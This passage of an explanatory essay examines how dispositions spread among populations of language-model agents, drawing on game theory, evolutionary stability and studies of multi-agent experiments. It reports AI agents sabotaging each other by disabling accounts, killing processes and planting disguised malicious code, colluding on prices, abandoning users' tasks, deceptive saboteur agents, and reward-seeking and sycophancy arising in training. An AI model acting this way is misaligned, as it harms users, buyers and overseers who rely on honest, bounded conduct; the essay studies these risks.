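| 64 | 128 | 75% |

Groups do worst when they fall one contributor short, because 31 agents contribute for nothing. Contributions beyond the 32nd are also wasted, so universal cooperation loses a quarter of the possible welfare. Willis and colleagues found that groups did best when about half of their programs were Collective. Claude's groups reached high welfare with a Collective share of about 40%, while GPT's needed about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. Groups with larger Collective shares contributed too much.

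In groups with a Selfish majority, results worsened faster as the group grew. Chance alone explains some of this. If each agent independently has a 40% probability of contributing, at least half the agents will contribute 52% of the time in a group of 4, 7% of the time in a group of 64, and less than 0.1% of the time in a group of 256. This is because the share of agents who contribute usually stays closer to the average in larger groups. For the same reason, if the probability is 60%, larger groups are more likely to reach half.

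A group that contributes exactly what it needs has no margin for a single lapse. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the game in which six agents each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, all six lose their remaining units with a known probability. An equal share of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

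Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed 2 units per round, and groups of six copies reached the target every time. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so groups of its copies reached the target in 2% of games. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in 11 of 30 games. The groups that failed typically fell short by 2 units out of 120. If the probability of disaster is 90%, that shortfall reduces what each Gemini agent can expect to keep from 20 units to 2.

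Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could absorb the same Qwen agent because they contributed more than necessary. Grok's groups always reached the target, but contributing so much left its agents with only 5 units each on average, compared with 20 for Gemini's. An unusually generous member can also rescue a group. Adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents enabled most of those groups to succeed.

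Huynh and colleagues also found that the models adapted poorly to the level of risk. Four of the five contributed about the same amount at every positive level, and four contributed even when the risk was zero. Qwen and Grok still gave away about 30 of their 40 units when five scripted partners never contributed, which put the target out of reach. Unlike the conditional cooperators in the human experiments, such agents keep contributing when others don't, so they don't start a decline in cooperation but are open to exploitation.

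The prompt partly explains this behaviour, because it included the instruction that the group "must" reach the target but gave the individual player no goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk. But both still gave about 20 units at 10% risk, even though an agent that cared only about its average payoff would have done better in a group where nobody contributed.

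### When one member can use up the stock

In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, agents harvest from a stock that regrows. Each round, a restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the stock, and an intensive one takes all of it. If a share *c* of the agents is always restrained, the rules imply that the stock settles at

3/*c* − 2/*c*²

of its full size, as long as *c* is above two thirds. With 10% intensive agents the stock settles at 86%, and with 30% at 20%. If a third or more of the agents are intensive, it shrinks towards nothing. This tipping point comes from the resource, and it exists even if no agent responds to any other.

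Agents that watch the stock can do better or worse than this. Most programs in this game seem to have based their choices more on the remaining stock than on the other agents' behaviour. Claude's Selfish programs harvested heavily at first but often held back later, when the stock was probably running low. Gemini's programs would have ranked first in a test limited to groups of four, where they did well at every mixture, but a group of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's Collective programs reached only 50% welfare. Claude's and GPT's Collective programs did well at every group size.

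A selfish agent does more damage if nothing limits how much it can take. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) simulates four agents that discuss how to share a resource, such as a fishery, and then each decide how much to take. In some runs, one of the four follows a plan for uncooperative behaviour such as greed, deception or panic buying. With GPT-4.1-mini, the resource lasted all 12 rounds in every run without the uncooperative agent. In runs with that agent, the resource never lasted all 12 rounds, and the average was 5.2. With GPT-5-mini, adding the uncooperative agent reduced the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 rounds from 100% to 20%.

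One agent in four is below the one-third limit of the common-pool game, but a defector in that game can take only its equal share of the stock. In the fishery, greedy agents and those that harvested early destroyed the resource fastest. Agents that harmed others only in response to overuse did the least damage.

These results show the effect of a capable saboteur more than that of ordinary selfishness. Kulshreshtha and colleagues generated several plans for each behaviour, selected the one that scored best on criteria including payoff and persuasiveness, and revised it after every turn. Four of the six models tested also failed to preserve the resource reliably without a saboteur. Llama 3.3 70B preserved it in only 20% of runs and Mistral-7B in none, so their collapses are weaker evidence of the effect of one bad member.

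### How punishment changes which minority matters

In most of these games, the only way to respond to a free rider is to stop cooperating, which also hurts the other cooperators. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt showed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) that outcomes change a lot when members can punish one another. They assume that some people dislike earning less than others, with strength *α*, and dislike earning more, with strength *β*, where *β* is at most *α* and less than 1. Each dislike is averaged over the other members of the group.

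Take the Zurich game with four members, where a token in the pot returns 0.4 to its giver. Three members contribute equally and one selfish member gives nothing. If one of the three withholds a token, that member

- saves 0.6 tokens,
- falls less far behind the free rider, which is worth *α*/3, and
- moves ahead of the other two contributors, which costs 2*β*/3.

The member will keep contributing only if 2*β*/3 is at least 0.6 + *α*/3. Since *β* can't exceed *α*, *β* would have to be at least 1.8, which the theory rules out. One selfish member is therefore enough to end all contributions, even if the other three would have cooperated among themselves.

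Now suppose a member can pay 0.2 tokens to take one token from somebody else, and that three of the four are selfish. If one of them withholds its contribution, punishing it narrows the fourth member's disadvantage by 0.8 for each token taken away. It also costs 0.2 tokens and puts the punisher 0.2 further behind each of the other two. Punishing is worthwhile if

0.8*α*/3 > 0.2 + 0.4*α*/3

which means that *α* is above 1.5. The selfish members can foresee this, so they contribute. A single member who is willing both to contribute and to punish can now hold three selfish ones to full cooperation. The decisive minority has changed from the free riders to the enforcers.

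In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), participants punished free riders heavily even though doing so cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further a free rider fell below the group's standard, the harsher the punishment.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five language model agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In some versions, one agent was a manager who saw everyone's contributions and could spend tokens to reward or punish, with each token changing the target's payoff by three. Without a manager or any communication, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4o contributed something almost every time, groups of Grok 3 did so 16% of the time, and groups of Qwen Plus never did.

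With a manager, Grok's cooperation rate rose to 100% and Qwen's to between 56% and 76%. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to enforcement, but the agents in these groups could also talk, unlike those in the baseline. In a separate experiment without managers, communication alone raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so most of the improvement may have come from talking. The baseline is also unstable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another under what appear to be the same conditions.

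Groups of five different models allow a fairer comparison, because their agents could talk with or without a manager. With an elected manager, all six combinations reached 99% to 100% cooperation. Without one, cooperation held up only in the combination that excluded Qwen, and fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the other five. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round.

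Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group of five can absorb one defector but not two without enforcement. Their best evidence that it can absorb one is that four Claude agents kept one Qwen agent cooperating, for a group cooperation rate of 99.5%. But the group without Grok also had only one of the two defectors, and its cooperation still declined. Who the other four members are seems to matter as much as the number of defectors. The figures also don't show that the cooperative members stopped contributing. A single agent in five that never contributes lowers the rate by 20 points, so the defectors' own behaviour could account for the whole decline. And because the measure counts any positive contribution as cooperation, it would miss members who kept contributing but gave less.

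How much an agent contributed did not predict how well it enforced cooperation. Grok rarely contributed in the baseline, but it was nearly as effective a manager as Claude, measured by its group members' earnings. GPT-4o contributed almost every time as an ordinary player but was not among the best elected managers.

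## When can a rare disposition spread until it is common?

The mix of dispositions in a real market of agents changes over time. A user whose assistant keeps losing money switches to the one a colleague recommends, and a developer drops a version that sells badly. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) lists further examples: a training loop keeps the instances whose actions earned a reward and drops the rest, customers go back to an instance that has already finished a job for them, and platforms ban instances that violate their rules.

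*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) argues that language-model agents meet the three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The agents vary because their models and prompts differ. They pass on behaviour, either from an earlier model to a later one or from one agent to another through the context. Users and developers favour the agents that do their jobs better. A disposition can therefore spread from one agent in a thousand to nearly all of them.

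### Residents and invaders

Suppose that nearly all agents in a population share one disposition, the *resident*, and a few have another, the *invader*. *Invasion* is the spread of the invader because it earns more than the resident. While invaders are rare, almost every agent's partners are residents, so we only need to compare what each type earns against residents. The invader's earnings minus the resident's are the *invasion fitness*. (Biologists define it as the invader's growth rate, which has the same sign if agents copy whatever earns more.) The invader spreads, at least at first, if its invasion fitness is positive, and dies out if it is negative.

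John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the related idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy* in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), which asked why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. It is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everybody follows it. Write *E*(*A*, *B*) for what a player using *A* earns against a player using *B*. Then *S* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *M*, either

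*E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*M*, *S*)

or the two are equal and

*E*(*S*, *M*) > *E*(*M*, *M*)

The second condition covers invaders that do as well against residents as residents do against each other. Such invaders can become more common by chance until they begin to meet one another. To stop them from spreading further, residents must do better against invaders than invaders do against each other.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let each pair of agents play it repeatedly. After every round there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. A *reciprocator* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, a rule better known as tit for tat. A defector always defects, and an unconditional cooperator always cooperates. On average, a game earns the player on the left:

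| | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| **Defector** | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A lone defector among reciprocators earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while the reciprocators earn 30 from each other. Its invasion fitness is 14 − 30 = −16, so it does not spread. A lone reciprocator among defectors also does not spread, but it falls short by only one point, earning 9 while the defectors earn 10.

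The picture changes if several reciprocators arrive together. When they make up a share *x* of the population, a reciprocator averages 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) and a defector averages 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*). The reciprocators earn more once *x* exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. With an average of *n* rounds instead of ten, the limit is

1 / (2*n* − 3)

which is a third of the population for three rounds and about half a percent for a hundred. With two rounds or fewer, reciprocators can't outearn defectors at any share. Agents that deal with a stranger once and never again therefore get no protection from tit for tat.

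### When cooperation hides a weakness

As long as reciprocators and unconditional cooperators meet only each other, they all cooperate in every round and earn 30, whatever their proportions. But a lone defector's payoff depends on the proportions. If a share *u* of the population cooperates unconditionally, the defector averages 50*u* + 14(1 − *u*), which is more than 30 once *u* exceeds 4/9.

| Unconditional cooperators | Cooperation before the defector arrives | What each resident earns | What a lone defector earns |
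|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30 | 14 |
| 40% | 100% | 30 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 100% | 30 | 32 |
| 100% | 100% | 30 | 50 |

A tester could not tell these four populations apart by watching the agents interact with each other. Their average cooperation score is 100% both in the population that resists defectors and in the one that lets them earn 50 points a game. To distinguish the populations, the tester would have to add a scripted defector and see what it earned, or test single agents against a partner that defects.

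Nothing keeps the share of unconditional cooperators below 4/9. They earn exactly as much as reciprocators when there are no defectors, so reciprocity fails both conditions for evolutionary stability and the proportions of the two can drift. Vallinder and Hughes describe the same weakness in reputation-based rules, where an agent helps only those with a record of helping others. An agent that helps everyone avoids the work of punishing free riders and loses nothing by doing so. Once such agents take over, free riders can return.

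An invasion need not be permanent. Let *c*, *t* and *d* be the shares of unconditional cooperators, reciprocators and defectors. Defectors outearn reciprocators only while

20*c* + *d* > 16*t*

Defectors hurt the unconditional cooperators most, so the unconditional cooperators' share, *c*, falls fastest. Once they are gone, the defectors' share starts to fall if enough reciprocators are left. Otherwise, everybody ends up defecting.

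### No pure strategy is safe against every mixture

More careful forms of reciprocity can also be invaded. In *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1987), Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that when future rounds matter enough, for any pure strategy (one that doesn't randomise), some mixture of other strategies can invade it. Their proof relies on a rival that behaves exactly as the common strategy does when the two meet, but does better against some third strategy. The rival gains as long as the third strategy keeps turning up.

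An ordinary reciprocator plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. A *suspicious* reciprocator defects in the first round and then copies in the same way. When the two meet, they take turns exploiting each other, and the ordinary one averages 23.7. A *patient* reciprocator defects only after its partner defects twice in a row. Against a suspicious partner, it therefore cooperates despite the first defection, both cooperate from the second round, and it earns 27. Patient and ordinary reciprocators earn 30 with each other and with their own kind, so a small, steady supply of suspicious agents gives the patient ones an advantage, and they gradually replace the ordinary ones.

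Suspicious agents can go from rare to common once about 65% of the residents are patient, because they then outearn the residents. A suspicious agent earns 26.3 against an ordinary reciprocator but 32 against a patient one. The cooperation rate would not have looked worrying before the patient share reached that level.

The title of a later paper, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, states the conclusion bluntly. The result doesn't imply that every cooperative population will collapse, because the right mixture of invaders has to appear, which may take a long time or never happen. But since the theorem concerns combinations of opponents, a developer can't certify a disposition as safe in a population by testing it against a list of single opponents.

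### Grouping like with like

A rare reciprocator fails among defectors because it almost never meets another reciprocator. Suppose that a share *r* of each agent's games is with agents of its own type, and the rest are with random members of the population. A very rare reciprocator then averages 30*r* + 9(1 − *r*), while a defector still earns 10. The reciprocator does better once *r* exceeds 1/21, which is just under one game in twenty.

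Strong grouping can protect even unconditional cooperators in a game played once. Rare cooperators average 3*r* and the defectors around them earn 1, so cooperators can start to spread when *r* is above a third. When *r* is above a half, defectors can't invade a population of cooperators. Between a third and a half, the two types coexist.

Companies unintentionally create such grouping when they run many copies of one agent that deal mostly with one another. However, grouping by position in a network may help a rare disposition less than the arithmetic suggests. *Why humans might help strangers* notes that clusters of cooperators do well in simulations, but that experiments with people on spatial networks have not confirmed this.

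Agents can also group by choosing their partners. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* simulated agents that decide whether to help others based on the others' reputations. Cooperation averaged 52% when agents met at random and 96% when they could choose their partners. But *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a player can leave a partnership and find someone new, its old partner can no longer discipline it. A defector that earns 5 in its first round with each reciprocator and then moves on earns more than everyone who stays. Partner choice therefore helps cooperation most when an agent's record follows it to the next partner, and AI agents that can open a new account in seconds may not have such a record.

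### What chance does in small populations

Invasion fitness describes averages over a very large population. In a small one, a disposition with a disadvantage can spread by luck, and one with an advantage can disappear. Suppose 20 agents all play one another. At each step, a randomly picked agent adopts the disposition of an agent picked with probability proportional to its earnings. A disposition that makes no difference to earnings has a 1 in 20 chance of spreading from one agent to all.

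A lone reciprocator among 19 defectors earns less than they do, and reciprocators earn more than defectors only once there are three of them. But their advantage is then large enough that a lone reciprocator's disposition spreads to the whole group 12% of the time, more than twice as often as a neutral newcomer's. A lone defector's disposition spreads through a group of 19 reciprocators in about one in 15,000 attempts.

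Defectors have an easier route than invading a population of reciprocators directly. A lone unconditional cooperator among reciprocators earns the same as they do, so it takes over in 1 of 20 attempts. If a defector then appears, it takes over 44% of the time. The two steps together succeed about 2% of the time, more than 300 times as often as direct invasion. The first step lowers neither cooperation nor earnings, so monitoring them would not detect it.

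Whether a rare disposition spreads also depends on which dispositions can appear. Models usually assume that a change can turn any strategy into any other with equal probability. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) replaced this with other reasonable assumptions in two classic models and found less cooperation in both. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found that evolution in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can lead to cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replace old ones, and how much players remember. For AI agents, new dispositions come from edited prompts, further training and new releases. Nobody has a good estimate of which dispositions these changes tend to produce, so theoretical results that depend on such an estimate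 are hard to apply to AI agents.

### Selection needs variance, and so may cooperation

The *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970, gives the change in the average of any trait from one period to the next. Let *z* be an agent's trait and *w* its relative success, meaning the number of copies it leaves divided by the population's average. Then

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average of (*w* × Δ*z*)

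The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection and is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference between an agent's trait and that of its copies, so this term accounts for imperfect copying and any change in the agents themselves.

The covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the line that best predicts success from the trait. In a population of 90 reciprocators and 10 defectors, the trait is 1 for a defector and 0 for a reciprocator. Reciprocators earn 27.9 on average and defectors 13.6, or 1.05 and 0.51 relative to the population's average. The slope is −0.54 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the covariance is −0.049. If agents leave copies in proportion to their earnings, the share of defectors falls by that amount, from 10% to about 5%.

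If every agent is the same, the variance is zero and selection cannot change the average trait, however large the rewards. If two fleets start with the same average trait and the same incentives, the one with twice the variance will change twice as much. Variance lets a market remove harmful agents, but it also lets a harmful disposition spread if it is profitable.

In *Variation in Behaviour Promotes Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2004), McNamara, Barta and Houston argued that variation in a population can help cooperation evolve. They studied a repeated game in which both players know the number of rounds. Each player cooperates until a round of its own choosing, or until its partner defects, and defects from then on. In a uniform population, cooperation unravels. If everybody first defects in round 8, a player does better by defecting in round 7. Once everybody does that,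 a player does better by defecting in round 6, and so on back to the first round. But when mutation kept the population varied enough, McNamara and colleagues found that high levels of cooperation evolved.

The payoffs above show why. An agent that waits one more round before defecting

- gains 2 points if its partner would have waited longer still,
- loses 2 if its partner defects in that next round, and
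- loses 1 if its partner defects in the current one.

If partners in a ten-round game are equally likely to first defect in any round from 1 to 10 or to never defect, the best round to begin defecting is round 9, well after the average partner has begun. Waiting is worthwhile because a partner may be unusually cooperative, which can't happen in a population where all agents have the same disposition.

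In the simulations of reputation with random partners, adding some agents that could only defect raised the level of cooperation. This may be because defectors give reciprocators an advantage over unconditional cooperators. Against a defector, a reciprocator earns 9 and an unconditional cooperator earns 0, so if a share *d* of the population always defects, reciprocators earn 9*d* more on average. A few permanent defectors thus stop unconditional cooperators from gradually replacing reciprocators, a change that would leave the population defenceless but would not be visible in a cooperation rate of 100%.

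Variation isn't reliably good for cooperation, though. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* simulated 100 players and varied the rate at which new strategies appeared. Cooperation was highest, at 82.5%, with no new strategies, and fell to 75.6% at the highest rate tested. The differences between neighbouring rates were mostly smaller than the statistical error, so moderate variation probably made little difference there. The paper also notes that the uniform population was vulnerable in theory to new strategies, which fits the earlier examples. The simulation with no new strategies could not test this.

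### When users copy what pays

Willis and colleagues used the programs that three language models had written under Collective and Selfish instructions to simulate a market of users who copy one another. Each of 512 users chose a model and an attitude, and received a random program of that kind. Users played in random groups, four games each, and then compared themselves with a random peer. A user copied the peer's model and attitude with probability

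1 / (1 + e^(−(peer's payoff − own payoff)))

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Occasionally a user changed model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the last 100 generations:

| Game | Selfish share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
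| Public goods | 60% | 65% | 89% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 82% | 57% | 91% | 23% |
| Common pool | 44% | 91% | 81% | 15% |

With groups of 64, selfishness became dominant in all three games, which left nearly everybody worse off. This happened even though users only slightly favored copying peers with higher payoffs. A user copied a peer with the same payoff 50% of the time and a peer whose payoff was 0.1 higher 52.5% of the time. These small advantages were enough because they accumulated over many generations.

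Users copied both the model and the attitude. In the public goods and collective-risk games with large groups, most users ended up with GPT-5.4 Mini and a Selfish instruction (65% and 80%). In the common-pool game with groups of four, 84% ended up with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, divided almost equally between the two attitudes, so selection there favored a model but had little effect on attitude. Random changes alone would produce a 50% Selfish share, so the 60% and 44% in the table suggest only weak selection in either direction.

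Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because of group selection. If half the users choose Collective programs, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of them by chance, and the members of those groups do very well. Chance then has the same effect as grouping like with like, but it would practically never produce a group of 64 with only Collective programs. Group size also changed the incentive to contribute. For each unit given to the public good, a contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing is almost twice as large in the larger group. Because both effects depend on group size, the runs can't separate the two explanations.

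In the collective-risk game, the Collective programs may have made the invasion easier by regularly giving more than the group needed. A member of such a group can stop contributing and gain without endangering the target. Defectors benefit from the generosity of unconditional cooperators in a similar way.

The simulated users cared only about payoff, had no brand loyalty, and could switch freely. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as the states towards which imitation pulls a population, without giving a timescale or a forecast. The results depended on how strongly payoffs influenced copying, but larger groups remained riskier at every strength they tested.

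An older experiment by Vallinder and Hughes shows that selection for high earners doesn't always favour selfishness. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice as much. No two agents met again, but donors saw how their partner had recently behaved. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived and six new agents replaced the rest, each writing its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies. The experiment ran for ten generations. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with much higher scores than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. The Claude agents' strategies punished free riders in increasingly elaborate ways, while the GPT-4o agents became steadily less trusting.

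Keeping the richer half of a group should favour agents that give little, so the growth of cooperation among the Claude agents probably came from the transmission term in the Price equation, which covers changes between one generation and the next. New agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own instead of copying them, and the new strategies could be more cooperative than any of the originals. The models date from 2024 and results varied from run to run, so the ranking of the models is now mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still a reason not to treat imitation as pure copying when the imitator is a language model.

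### When training reinforces what scores

Selection also acts before deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The "population" here is one model's possible outputs, and a disposition spreads when the model shows it more often.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) showed in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the Price equation applies exactly to LLM post-training. An output's relative success is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in outputs whose probability rises, even if the grader does not score the trait. They compare this with the widowbird, whose long tail is correlated with mating success but does not help it hold a territory.

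The first experiment used a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Training rewarded only quality, yet a trait that tended to accompany quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor answers became rarer. The second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Sycophancy was measured as the tendency to follow a wrong hint, and the equation's running total closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

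For traits measurable from the output, the Price equation is true by definition, so the match mainly confirms that a modest number of samples gives a good estimate of the covariance. That is useful for monitoring a training run, but a developer can't use the equation to predict which traits will accompany high scores.

The accuracy of the grader can decide which way selection goes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a grader that makes mistakes, and finds that the sign of one number determines the outcome:

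*J* = share of correct answers it accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts

If *J* is positive, wrong ways of reasoning decline toward extinction, even when the grader is noisy. If *J* is zero, there is no selection, and if it is negative, selection favors the wrong ways of reasoning. *J* plays the same role as invasion fitness, because its sign determines which kind of reasoning spreads and its size affects only the speed.

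*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring such pressures developed by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One of these is *reward-seeking*, the disposition to work out what the grader will reward and do it. Reward-seeking can gain on every task, while a habit suited to one kind of task gains only when that kind comes up. In the simplified model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start as a very rare way of reasoning and still come to dominate if training is diverse enough.

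Evidence on real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that models sided more with their grader as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

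Selection during training matters for the mix of dispositions because developers can deploy one model as a million agents. If a trait spreads through the model's outputs during training, all of those agents have it on the day of release, so it doesn't have to spread through the market one user at a time.

### How far the analogy with evolution goes

Deployed agents don't reproduce. Instead, people copy prompts, renew subscriptions or release new versions, so an agent's success depends on what those people can see and care about. A user may care about getting a task done at a low price, and an agent that does this by harming strangers may look as good as an honest one, or better. Dispositions can also spread without a user deciding to copy anything. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a goal that arises in one deployed instance might pass to others through persistent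 memory or shared context. The mathematics of invasion still applies, since it requires only that some dispositions become more common than others because of what they earn, but one has to find out in each case who does the selecting and by what standard.

The assumption that invaders start out rare is less likely to hold. A developer that serves a tenth of the market can turn all its agents into reciprocators in one release. This puts their share above 1/17, the threshold that would have kept them from spreading if they had arrived one at a time. A large release can also do damage. A developer with half the market might train its agents never to retaliate, perhaps because customers find retaliation unpleasant. Cooperation would stay at 100%, but an agent that defected would now do better than one that cooperated. A few large developers also make only a few independent choices, so luck may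 affect the outcome more than it would if millions of agents each chose independently.

Unlike natural selection, developers can also look ahead. They can test a disposition against likely invaders before release and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Withdrawal works well when one company runs all the copies, but much less well for models with published weights, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it. Developers also have to notice the problem in time, and a population that has lost its resistance shows no sign of it until a defector arrives. Removing the first defector may not be enough by then, because if users have seen what it earned, some will have written the same instruction for agents that run on other models.

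## Is a population of near-identical agents safer than a varied one?

When one model runs as a thousand agents, the agents differ mainly in their context. Suppose the model invents a figure whenever an expense claim has no receipt, which happens with 1% of claims. If each copy handles its own claims and receipts go missing at random, the copies fail independently. If instead a faulty upload strips the receipts from every claim on one day in a hundred, all the copies handling claims that day fail together. The risk from a uniform fleet therefore depends less on differences between agents than on which situations trigger the bad behaviour and how many copies meet them at once.

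Let each of *N* agents misbehave with probability *p*, and let every pair of agents have correlation *c*, which is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always act alike. Each agent contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) to the number misbehaving, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of *c* × *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *N*² gives the variance of the misbehaving share:

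*p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *c*]

The 1/*N* term shrinks as the fleet grows because independent lapses average out, but the term with *c* does not shrink. With *p* = 1% and *N* = 1,000, ten agents misbehave on an average day. The standard deviation is about 3 agents if *c* is 0 and 32 if *c* is 0.1, so even a modest correlation makes the daily variation ten times as large. Lapses among a thousand agents with that correlation average out no better than lapses among ten independent agents, and adding more correlated agents hardly improves the averaging.

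The formula gives the size of the swings but not the chance of a particular bad day. For that, one has to assume how the fleet's misbehaviour rate varies from day to day. The table uses a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1:

| Correlation | Standard deviation (agents) | Chance that at least one of 1,000 misbehaves | Chance that 100 or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99.996% | practically nil |
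| 0.01 | 10 | 91% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 35% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 1% |

Correlation between agents makes misbehaviour less frequent but more widespread when it occurs. At a correlation of 0.1, about two days in three pass without any misbehaviour, but an average of 29 agents misbehave on each of the remaining days. Days when at least a hundred agents misbehave are more common at 0.1 than at perfect correlation, where either all thousand agents misbehave or none do.

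### Anthropic's experiments with copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) shows how often near-identical agents can make the same choices. Anthropic gave groups of its Claude models a series of shared tasks. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which computes realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

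Those coincidences did little harm. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Constant requests might well have worked for one agent if the others had been patient, but they were useless once every agent made them.

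In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered their earnings. Sameness could have helped them, since an agent that is sure its partner will make the same choice does better by cooperating.

But sameness hurt buyers when Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers. The agents had identical wholesale costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Anthropic reports no comparison with groups of different models. Variety may protect buyers. Lee's market of four different models was more competitive than the markets made up of copies of one model, though this may have been due to chance.

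Copies can also fight one another if their instructions conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

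How the conflict ended depended on the model, with 120 four-hour episodes run for each. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or were never resolved. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability did not simply mean less aggression. Some Mythos 5 agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losing agents then abandoned what their own users had asked for.

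The instructions caused these conflicts, but the shared disposition largely determined how they ended. The outcome in a uniform fleet therefore depends on one model, whose three copies either all make peace or all keep escalating. Anthropic did not test mixed trios, but their results might not fall halfway between these two outcomes. Anthropic counted a truce only if every agent agreed to it, so one stubborn agent could prevent it, as under the weakest-link rule.

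Copies of one model can also differ usefully if they divide up the work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum and could choose where to look, and they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Agents of the same model that worked alone on assigned sections of code found 21, but used about a quarter as much computation. About half of the group's finds were outside the assigned sections, and within those sections the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the same model found mostly different flaws when its copies worked differently.

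Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and presumably won't all be Claudes. It still expects agents that face the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### When mixed agents overloaded a shared resource

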